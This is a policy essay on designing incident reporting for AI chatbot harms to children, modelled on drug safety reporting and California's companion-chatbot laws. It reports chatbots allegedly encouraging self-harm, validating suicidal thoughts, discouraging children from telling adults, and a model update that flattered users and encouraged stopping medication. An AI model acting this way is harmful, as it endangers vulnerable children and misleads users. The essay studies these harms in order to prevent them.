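# Designing post-deployment incident reporting for AI harms to children: lessons from drug safety

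## How drug safety reporting works and why AI products for children may need it

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports of suspected harm from medicines after they are on the market. Many of these are spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or parent suspects that a medicine has caused harm and chooses to tell the regulator, outside any planned study. The person reporting does not need proof. Regulators search the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new or changed risk and deserve investigation. They then decide whether to warn doctors, change the dosing advice or take the medicine off the market.

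The AI products that children use have no reporting system as established as the one for drugs. These products include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps in which a chatbot plays a friend or a fictional character, and toys that talk using a language model. An incident is an event in which someone suspects that such a product's behaviour harmed a child. Often only the child, a parent, a teacher or a clinician can notice it. The developer that builds the model and the operator that offers the product (sometimes the same company) may never hear about it. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, noted in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that commercial chatbots currently lack incident reporting, independent safety testing and effective safeguards.

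### What testing before release can miss

A company may win approval for a new medicine after testing it in as few as 1,500 patients, according to *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters, 2004), a study of the UK's reporting system. Trials of that size reveal the common side effects. Rarer ones tend to appear later, when many more people take the medicine under less controlled conditions.

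The rule of three estimates how much harm testing could have missed. If n tests show no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30. To derive it, suppose each test independently has the same chance p of showing harm. The chance that all n tests show no harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. If a trial of 1,500 patients finds no cases of a reaction, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 500.

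Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds nothing harmful. The rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 a day in a product with a million daily conversations. The real number may be zero, but the tests could also easily miss a rate far below 0.1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, 3,000 tests would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing, while the product would produce about 100 harmful conversations a day. To lower the upper limit from 1,000 a day to three, the developer would need a million tests with no harmful results.

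The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Drug trials enrol patients, whereas chatbot testers are often adults or scripts playing the part of a child. Testers who deliberately probe known weak points may detect the harms they have thought of more reliably than 3/n suggests. A clean result is weaker evidence that a chatbot is free of harms that nobody anticipated or that build up over weeks of conversation. Testing works best on frequent failures. In a simulation study by Clark (2025), reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), 90% of the companion and emotional-support chatbots backed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from other people. A few test conversations are enough to find a failure that common.

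### From thalidomide to national reporting schemes

Medicine built its reporting systems after the thalidomide disaster. The drug went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1956 and reached the UK in April 1958. The manufacturer promoted it strongly for morning sickness, and it entered 46 countries between 1958 and 1960. German doctors reported the first babies with malformed limbs in 1959, but the manufacturer firmly denied any connection when people raised their suspicions. The drug left the German and British markets in late 1961. Metters gives an estimate of 10,000 cases worldwide, over 500 of them in the UK. Britain had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines at the time.

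The British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. On 4 May 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor asking for prompt reports of "any untoward condition" that might be the result of drug treatment. The committee deliberately asked for reports on suspicion alone, because a doctor who waited for proof would report too late to protect the next patient. Dunlop promised that replies would be confidential and would not be used for disciplinary purposes. The reply cards were yellow, and the system became known as the Yellow Card scheme.

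The Yellow Card scheme first took reports from doctors and dentists, later from coroners, pharmacists and nurses, and since 2005 from patients and the public. It receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* by Cave, chief safety officer of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme. It now covers medicines, vaccines, blood products, e-cigarettes and medical devices, and MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* counts software, apps and artificial intelligence among the devices. This coverage does not help much with the products children use most, because a homework chatbot or companion app with no medical purpose is not ordinarily a medical device.

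The United States has separate reporting systems for drugs and vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System, FAERS, takes reports about drugs and biological products. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors and consumers may send their own. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, VAERS, which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, takes reports of health problems that follow vaccination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites VAERS as one of its precedents for AI. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, pools the reports that national centres forward, so that analysts can notice reactions too rare to show up clearly in any one country's reports.

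### One report through the chain

The case of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how a report can lead to a decision. Some patients taking it developed calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal.

A patient or clinician first sends the MHRA a description of the reaction and the name of the suspected medicine. Since 2000, health professionals have given initials, an age and their own reference number instead of the patient's name, so they can find the patient again if the agency has questions. Staff then code the report by translating the reporter's words into standard terms from a shared medical dictionary, so that a search for one reaction finds every report of it, however the reporters phrased it. Next, they check for duplicates and missing details, and contact the reporter if necessary. Doctors, pharmacists and scientists at the agency consider whether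 the medicine may be involved or whether the event would have happened anyway.

A single report seldom settles that question. In the warfarin case, Cave writes, the agency had only a few reports, but the disease was serious enough for staff to treat them as a possible signal. A few reports of a common complaint such as headache would mean little, and analysts would need to compare the drug's reports statistically with those of other drugs. An extensive search for further evidence on warfarin followed, and it ended with a new warning in the drug's product information.

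Other signals have led to stronger measures. Metters lists safety problems that the scheme helped identify between 1995 and 2003, including psychiatric reactions to the acne drug isotretinoin, which led to better warnings, and serious heart reactions to the stomach drug cisapride, which the UK suspended in 2000. The antipsychotic sertindole left the market in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac death and returned in 2002 with more warnings. Regulators can therefore act on incomplete evidence and revise the decision later.

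Even a large number of reports does not show how often a reaction occurs, because nobody knows how many reactions went unreported. The scheme also does not record exposure, meaning how many people took the medicine and how much they took.

### How many children use chatbots, and what harms people allege

The newest US figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% had used AI in their free time, including 77% of teenagers. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and 36% of 9-year-olds, had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Weekly use was 47% among teenagers and 26% among 9- to 12-year-olds.

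Estimates of emotional use vary far more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, about three in ten did so daily, and 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one. A year later the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. In that survey, 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Some of the difference may be real growth, but the surveys also covered different ages and asked different questions. Because turning to a chatbot when stressed is a much broader category than seeking emotional support, designers of a reporting system that needs a denominator cannot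 simply pick one of these numbers.

Families, clinicians and researchers describe harms that include emotional dependence, delusional thinking, sexual exploitation, self-harm and suicide. JCOTS counted five wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI as of November 2025, involving both adults and minors. The suits allege that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Surveys suggest that harmful exchanges may be common. In a 2026 study by Hinduja and Patchin, cited by Nagata and colleagues, 47.1% of 3,466 US adolescents reported at least one chatbot-related harm, and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If those answers are accurate, these harms are far more common than the events a rare-event system is designed to find. But the answers are self-reports, and what a teenager remembers as encouragement may look different in the actual conversation.

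It is also hard to tell what harm the chatbots caused. The JED researchers found that young people who used AI while in distress reported worse mental health, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI use or the worse mental health came first. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Drug safety specialists call this problem confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for taking a medicine also raises the risk of the harm. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of antidepressants, which can look responsible for suicidal thoughts because severely depressed patients are more likely to receive them. The same problem arises when children confide in a chatbot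 because they are already unhappy.

### The California case for adverse event reporting

The fullest official argument for bringing this kind of system to AI is the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. The report covers the most capable general-purpose models, not children's products in particular, though California has since passed separate rules on chatbots and children. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so governments need some way to learn what happens after release.

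The main benefit they see is that regulators would not have to list every possible harm in advance. Regulators would learn from reports about harms they had not thought of, and companies that learned of a shared weakness could fix it before it caused a larger failure. They also expect the cost to be modest, because a company has to file a report only when an event occurs. They recommend compulsory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, with reports going to agencies that already have authority over the harm. The closest existing tool they describe is the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It draws mainly on press coverage, so a child's bad experience that never becomes news would not appear there.

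The paper acknowledges that regulators must define a reportable event, pay people to read the reports, and cope with many events going unreported even where the law requires a report. The US cybersecurity agency's system for cyber incidents may cost billions of dollars over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of modest cost, although the paper predicts far greater benefits.

Two of their recommendations need care when children are involved. They advise starting with a narrow set of harms, since broad criteria have swamped other systems with irrelevant reports. But a narrow list will tend to exclude the unforeseen harms that justify the system, unless the form leaves room for them and someone regularly reads what people write there. They also suggest that developers who test enough before release could be exempt from compulsory reporting. The rule of three counts against this,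 because a product can pass thousands of tests and still cause rare harms.

### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

The comparison with medicines is weakest where the product itself can change. A tablet of warfarin has the same active ingredient this year as last, but an operator can replace a chatbot's model, rewrite its instructions or loosen a safety setting overnight and keep the same product name. A useful report therefore has to identify the exact model, system instructions and safety settings in use when the incident happened. Most parents have no way of knowing these details, so the operator would have to supply them. Without them, analysts would be grouping reports about different products as if they were about one.

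Chatbot output also varies between conversations. JCOTS explains that a language model generates its replies by probability, and even its developer does not know in advance how it will answer. An investigator who retypes a child's message and receives a harmless reply therefore learns very little. Even a chatbot that gives a hundred harmless replies in a row could still produce harmful ones about 3% of the time.

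Chatbot use also has no fixed dose. A doctor can say how many milligrams a patient took, but an hour with a chatbot may be spent on algebra or on a long conversation about loneliness. Nagata and colleagues find that AI use is most strongly linked to poor mental health when young people use it to meet social or emotional needs. No one prescribes a chatbot, either. A doctor who starts a patient on a drug knows to watch for side effects, but only about half of the parents surveyed by McClain and colleagues said their teenager used chatbots.

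In other respects, incident reporting is easier for AI than for drugs. A Yellow Card contains someone's account of what happened after a patient took a drug. A chatbot's operator may hold a timestamped transcript of everything the child and the chatbot wrote. Investigators could then read the suspected cause directly, which drug regulators can almost never do. Operators can also count users and conversations, so they could supply some of the exposure data that the Yellow Card scheme lacks.

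Both advantages depend on the operator's cooperation and on what records it keeps. A child may have deleted the conversation, and a toy may not store audio. Handing a child's private messages to a regulator also raises privacy problems. A transcript cannot show what happened after the child stopped typing. The many 9- to 12-year-olds on services that require users to be 13 may well appear in the operator's records as teenagers or adults.

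## What counts as a reportable incident

A report about a child and a chatbot may describe an incident, a hazard or a flaw, or it may be a complaint about something else. Suppose an update to a companion app disables its filter for self-harm content. The broken filter is a flaw, a fault in the product that exists whether or not any child encounters it. If the app then encourages a 13-year-old to hurt herself, that behaviour is a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly harm a child but is not known to have done so. It becomes an incident when someone suspects that it did harm her, for example because her father finds the conversation after she has injured herself.

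A complaint is any message from a dissatisfied user. The father's email to the company is a complaint that describes an incident, while an email about the subscription price is only a complaint. Staff have to read every complaint, because parents will not know these terms and may describe an incident in an email with the subject line "refund".

### Where existing definitions draw the line

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury to health, including mental health, as well as violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

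The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). It classifies potential harm without such an event as an "issue". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD counts them as hazards.

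If the girl's sister read the screen and fetched a parent before the girl hurt herself, the database would call the event an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. If the app's own safeguard had cut off the reply, the database's editors would usually leave the event out. The OECD would call the event with the sister a hazard. The OECD's distinction suits a reporting system for children better, because the count of incidents then includes only suspected harm. The system can still accept near misses and file them as hazards.

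The database's editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That question is sensible for people who publish allegations about named companies, but a parent filling in a form usually cannot answer it.

### "Covered harm" in California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to assess and reduce risks to children. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of "covered harm", all of which must be "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot":

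- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights
- unlawful discrimination.

Legislators kept this list but changed the wording on causation during the summer. The text of 25 June, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), covered harms "proximately caused by the use" of a companion chatbot. Proximate cause is a legal test that excludes harms too remote from the conduct. The final text drops "proximately", which may make causation easier to establish, though a court could still apply a similar limit. It also changes "the use" to "the child's use", which seems to narrow the definition. If a classmate used a companion chatbot to torment a child who had never used it, the June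 wording could have covered the harm, but the final wording apparently does not.

The law also lets outsiders report an "incident" to an operator and lets consumers send "complaints" to the Attorney General, but it defines neither term. An incident must concern a "child safety risk", meaning a reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm, so a hazard could qualify.

Operators should not copy the definition of covered harm into their reporting forms. Parents seldom know what caused a harm, and a new kind of harm may be one nobody foresaw. The "reasonable child" standard could also discourage reports about unusually vulnerable children. These limits make sense in a law that sets out what operators must prevent, but in a reporting form they would exclude some of the reports most useful to a safety system.

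### News events and individual experiences

Most existing AI incident databases collect events from published reports. The OECD's monitor takes its events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the monitor's data to track how coverage shifts between 14 themes, including child safety. Such a study measures media attention, which may rise or fall independently of the harm.

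Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents as of May 2024. The database also depends on published sources, which can delay its records. *Incident 1498* (AI Incident Database, 2026) concerns an 11-year-old who reportedly encountered sexual, violent and self-harm content on Character.AI, a companion app, after she began using it in June 2024. Her mother reportedly contacted the company that December. The Washington Post published the story a year later, and the database created its record from that one article in May 2026.

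*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting individual experiences instead. People affected by a particular AI system would report what happened to them, and an administrator would combine the reports and act on the patterns. The paper cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users complained online that the updated model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. That problem affected many people, and examples were easy to share. Complaints about a fault that affects a small group of children in private conversations are much less likely to spread online.

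The two kinds of database also count differently. In the AI Incident Database, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article, so ten articles about one child make one incident. Its editors may group later events with the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first incident. In a drug safety database, a report describes what happened to one patient, and each similar case is valuable because it adds to the count. A system for children's AI products needs one record per affected child for the same reason.

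### Why suspicion should be enough

The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports on suspicion, partly because proof comes too late. A doctor who waited for proof might also never get it, because they may see only one case of a new reaction in their career, and a single case is hard to tell from coincidence. The pattern appears only when someone collects cases from many doctors.

The argument for the same threshold in AI has four premises:

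1. The person who notices the harm usually cannot establish its cause.
2. Many reports together can point to a cause that no single reporter could establish.
3. Losing a true report costs more than receiving a mistaken one. Staff can set aside a weak report, but they cannot recover one that nobody sent.
4. A demand for certainty would exclude unfamiliar harms first, because people are most confident about harms they have already heard of.

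If individual reporters usually cannot establish cause, but combining their reports can help to do so, the system should accept any report in which someone suspects that an AI product harmed a child. Most parents cannot establish cause, though they may have more evidence than patients do. A parent may have the transcript, for example, but it cannot show why the child stopped eating. Combining reports works only if staff describe similar events in the same terms.

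The weakest premise is that a mistaken report does little harm, which is true only while nobody treats a report as a finding of fault. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting.

A reasonable objection to a low threshold is that it could flood the system with reports. If the 47.1% rate of chatbot-related harm in Hinduja and Patchin's survey held for 20 million American teenagers, and one in a hundred of those affected sent a report, the system would receive about 94,000 reports. The Yellow Card scheme receives about 60,000 a year. If one in ten sent a report, the total would pass 900,000, and staff could not read each one carefully.

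A system can reduce the number of reports by limiting what they can cover, while still accepting unproven suspicions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude routine outages and ordinary inconvenience, and a children's system could likewise exclude wrong homework answers and billing disputes. A parent who is unsure why a child has become withdrawn could still file a report. Staff would then need a quick way to decide which reports to read first.

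### What makes a report serious

Drug regulators sort reports by seriousness, which depends on the outcome. Under the international guideline they follow, a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Reviewers can also classify other medically important events as serious, such as those that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Seriousness differs from severity, which describes intensity, so a severe headache may not count as serious.

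These criteria work well because most are events a reviewer can check. Definitions of AI incidents are vaguer. The OECD's "serious AI incident" includes death and "serious harm" to health, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what that means. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from the information in two leading databases.

Most of the drug criteria can also apply to children's AI products. A report would be serious if the child died, attempted suicide or was otherwise in danger of dying, needed hospital or emergency mental health care, or was unable for a long time to do ordinary things such as going to school. Reviewers should also be able to mark other cases as serious, because many distressed children never reach a hospital.

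A hazard hasn't caused harm, so reviewers should assess the harm it could plausibly have led to. The OECD has a category for this, the "serious AI hazard". A chatbot message encouraging suicide should be a high priority even if the child who saw it laughed.

### A coding scheme for children's reports

Drug safety staff code reports using MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has more than 80,000 terms at its most detailed level, each belonging to progressively broader groups, so an analyst can search for related reactions together. For example, staff would code a patient's "feeling queasy" as "nausea", which is grouped under gastrointestinal disorders. They record seriousness in a separate field, so "nausea" has the same code whether or not it put the patient in hospital.

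A scheme for AI harms to children could work in the same way, with three main fields.

| Field | Question for the coder | Example codes |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | What did the product do, or fail to do? | Encouraged self-harm; expressed romantic interest; discouraged telling an adult; gave no crisis referral |
| Outcome for the child | What did anyone notice in the child? | No effect noticed; lost sleep; withdrew from friends; self-harm; death; not known |
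| Seriousness | Which criterion did the outcome meet, or could it plausibly have met? | Death; danger to life; hospital care; lasting loss of function; serious hazard; not serious |

MedDRA already has terms for many of the outcomes, including suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The behaviour codes would be new, but they could start from SB 1119's list of 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, such as the AI claiming to be human or urging a child to hide their use of it. As in MedDRA, detailed codes would belong to broader ones. "Told her it loved her" would be coded as "expressed romantic interest", within a group for romantic and sexual behaviour.

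Recording behaviour and outcome in separate fields keeps the coder from deciding too early what caused the harm. A single code such as "chatbot-induced self-harm" would combine a behaviour, an outcome and a judgement about cause. It would also hide the cases in which the same behaviour had a different outcome, or none.

Earlier AI schemes separate some of this information. The harm taxonomy described in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has separate fields for the system's role, the type of harm and its severity. However, the field for the system's role includes "direct cause" and "contributing factor", so the person reporting has to judge causation. Only seven of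 the framework's 29 fields are compulsory. The product's name and version are optional, as is the field that would identify the victim as a child. A system for reporting harms to children should always ask for these details, even if the operator has to supply the version later.

### Hard cases

If a chatbot shows a ten-year-old sexual content and nobody suspects harm, the event is a hazard, and the coder enters "no effect noticed". Under the OECD's definition, it could already be an incident if the exposure breached a law protecting the child's fundamental rights. Either way, the system should accept the report and mark it as a serious hazard. If the child starts having nightmares a month later and her parents suspect a connection, staff can reclassify it as an incident.

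A child's dependence on a chatbot that grows over months has no single moment to report. The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers it, and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. Staff should open one record for the child, with the date the use began and the date someone first noticed a problem. Long hours alone are weak grounds for a report, so the form should have fields for what the child has lost, such as sleep, friends or schoolwork, and what the chatbot did to prolong the conversations. The record should also list every model version in use during those months, since there may have been several.

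When an adult tester poses as a 12-year-old and receives a harmful reply, no child has been harmed, so the event is a hazard. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that remain inside testing, and one coding form at the AI Incident Database has a field for whether the event was a test or demonstration in controlled conditions. A children's system should accept these reports, since testers can often give the exact wording and settings, but it should count them separately because one tester with a script could quickly file more reports than many parents combined.

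Harm to a teenager who bypasses safeguards, perhaps by entering a false birth date, can still be a reportable incident. Perset and Aranda include intentional and unintentional misuse in their definition. Under European drug law, the harmful effects of overdose, misuse and medication errors also count as adverse reactions. The coder should record that the teenager bypassed a safeguard, because the developer needs to know how easily children can do so. Rejecting the report would hide that weakness, and a form that seemed to blame the child would probably discourage families from reporting.

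A harmful reply to a child using a parent's account is an incident if someone suspects harm, whatever age the operator has on file. A close parallel in drug safety is a child swallowing a parent's tablets, and MedDRA has a term for a child's accidental exposure to a product. The record should give both the child's real age and the age on the account. A reply that was acceptable for an adult points to a problem with age checks, while encouragement to self-harm would be a failure at any age.

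The last case is a chatbot that fails to respond when a child says she wants to die. Someone searching the transcript for harmful messages might find none. Perset and colleagues' "failure to act" category covers systems that do not detect or respond to something they were expected to handle. The expectation is fairly clear for companion chatbots in California, where the law requires operators to maintain a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It is less settled for a homework chatbot or a talking toy. The coder can still enter "gave no crisis referral" without deciding whether the operator had a duty to provide one. The report describes an incident if the child later comes to harm and someone suspects that a referral would have helped, and a serious hazard if she is safe.

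## Who collects reports and what the law requires

A father who finds a companion app's messages to his daughter could report them to the app's operator, to her school if the school provided the app, or to an outside body such as a regulator. His choice affects who can investigate the report and who can fix the problem.

Dai and colleagues propose a system with three parts: individual reports, a way of combining them over time, and action when the results call for it. They know of no system in mainstream use that has all three for AI.

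Combining reports can also show who is most at risk. Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination looked like a general risk at first, but later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that it mainly affected younger men. Linking reports to action matters just as much, because similar complaints can sit in a database for years if nobody has decided how many should prompt an investigation.

### Operators, schools and outside bodies

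An operator has the most information. It knows when it changed the model or a safety setting, and it can search its logs for similar conversations after receiving a report. It can also fix the product, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But an operator can ignore the reports it collects, ask for too narrow a range of them, or keep the findings to itself. A parent who writes to the company cannot tell whether other parents have reported the same thing.

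An organisation that uses a product can also collect reports about it. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathered clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a tool that writes notes from doctors' appointments. The hospital system could read those comments alongside the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. Its early findings concerned types of error that could affect patient safety. It could not change the scribe, but it could send feedback to the developer and tell clinicians how to use the tool more safely.

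A school that licenses a homework chatbot is in a similar position. Teachers may notice that a pupil has become withdrawn, and the school may have access to pupils' account logs and can switch the chatbot off the same day. But the school will miss what pupils do at home on their own accounts, and it will see very few serious cases. If a chatbot seriously harmed one pupil in 5,000 each year, a school of 1,000 pupils would see one case every five years on average, while a district of 500,000 would see about 100 a year. A school might also prefer to handle a bad case quietly because it chose the product.

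A clinic that treats a child for self-harm can describe the outcome more reliably than anyone else. But it usually had no part in choosing the chatbot the child used, has no contract with the operator, and may never see the transcript. Clinics would therefore be more useful for submitting reports than for collecting them.

A regulator or charity can compare the products of competing companies and has less reason to protect any of them, but it knows little beyond what people report and cannot change the products. Dai and colleagues expect its influence to come from publicity or legal pressure. Like a company, it can conceal findings, especially if the law makes them confidential.

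Drug manufacturers must forward reports to the FDA, which avoids some of these problems. The company can still investigate, but it is no longer the only one that knows about the reports. A system for children's AI products could likewise require operators to forward reports to an outside body, along with the model version and any relevant part of the transcript.

### Adam's Law in California

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. Forlini (2026) writes in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could set a national standard for chatbot rules, so gaps in its reporting provisions may spread to other states.

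The bill's final text, reproduced on CalMatters' bill tracker (2026), creates two channels for reports. Under the first, from 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use its companion chatbot must have a public mechanism through which "a third party" can report an incident regarding a child safety risk to the operator. The law does not specify what the operator must do with the report. It sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the operator to count reports or send them to a regulator. It also leaves "third party" undefined. A parent or teacher would presumably qualify, but a child reporting their own experience might not, and operators should accept those reports anyway.

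The second channel is a public mechanism for consumer complaints about companion chatbots, which the Attorney General must set up by 1 January 2028. Complaints can concern users of any age. The law does not require the Attorney General to analyse them, publish them or share them with operators. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* described a single reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", but the final text does not connect the two channels. If 15 parents complained about a fault to the operator and 15 others complained about it to the Attorney General, each office might know of only 15 complaints.

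Reporters have no right to read other people's reports. The June version of the bill would have given them that right, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text leaves it out. A good reason not to publish full reports is that a detailed account could identify a child even without a name. Publishing counts of coded reports for each product would avoid most of that risk and still show parents whether others had noticed the same problem.

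| Date | What begins under Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Operators' reporting channels and the duty to preserve certain conversations |
| 1 January 2028 | The Attorney General's complaint channel (latest date) |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits due; a chatbot released later needs one before release |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for operators with annual revenue under $500 million |

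#### Which products need a channel

The law probably covers some general chatbots as well as companion apps. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the legal definition depends on what a chatbot can do, such as meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and not on how the company markets it. The law exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The voice assistant exemption may also cover some talking toys. Colleges that offer a chatbot only for education are exempt too, but the law has no such exemption for schools, so a school district that provides a companion chatbot might count as an operator.

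McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

An operator that bars children does not need a reporting channel, but it must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. If a 12-year-old gets past the check on an adults-only app, her parents may find that the company has no reporting channel, even though their report would reveal a weakness in the age check. They could still complain to the Attorney General.

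#### Deaths and serious self-harm

If an operator knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, the law separately requires it to tell a parent if practicable, and to keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. The operator must keep the conversation in an exportable form and cannot delete the child's account during that time. The same duties apply after the operator has warned a parent of a credible and imminent threat. This rule will help investigators, who might otherwise find the transcript gone.

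However, Adam's Law does not require the operator to tell the Attorney General about the death. Unlike a drug company, the operator could therefore comply with the law without any regulator hearing of the case.

#### Audits, researchers and penalties

Independent auditors will check whether operators comply, first by 2029 and then every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change would make the chatbot riskier for children. The auditor must describe the operator's controls, including its reporting channel, and the operator's tests of whether its safety measures work. A good auditor would probably ask how staff handle reports, but the law does not require auditors to state how many reports there were or what they described.

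Outsiders will see little of the audit report. The operator sends the Attorney General a summary and posts a less detailed one on its website. The Attorney General can request the full report "for cause", but the operator may redact trade secrets and private information, and the report then stays confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same timetable. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

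Researchers get no special access. The June version would have let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data and required the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits, but the final text dropped both provisions. The June version also required risk assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use", whereas the final text requires the results and methods of the operator's evaluations and does not mention incident reports. An operator could therefore receive 500 reports about one fault and leave them out of its next risk assessment.

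Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of the law and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over harm from several kinds of violation, including inadequate crisis protocols, but not over a missing reporting channel.

Adam's Law provides for individual reports but leaves out the other two parts of Dai and colleagues' framework. It doesn't require anyone to combine the reports or to act on any patterns in them. Operators and the Attorney General could do both voluntarily, and the Attorney General could start by asking large operators for regular counts.

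### Crisis referrals under SB 243

California's earlier companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a different kind of report. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services. It must also describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from producing replies about them.

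These figures will be hard to interpret, because a referral shows that a safeguard worked at least in part. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two apps express suicidal thoughts in a year. One app detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while the other detects half and reports 5,000. The second app may look safer because it reports fewer referrals, but it missed 5,000 people, while the first missed 1,000.

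The count includes adults as well as children and does not show what happened to anyone after the referral. It would be more useful if operators also reported how many people in each age group used the product, and how many crises they found in a sample of conversations that had produced no referral.

### Frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act

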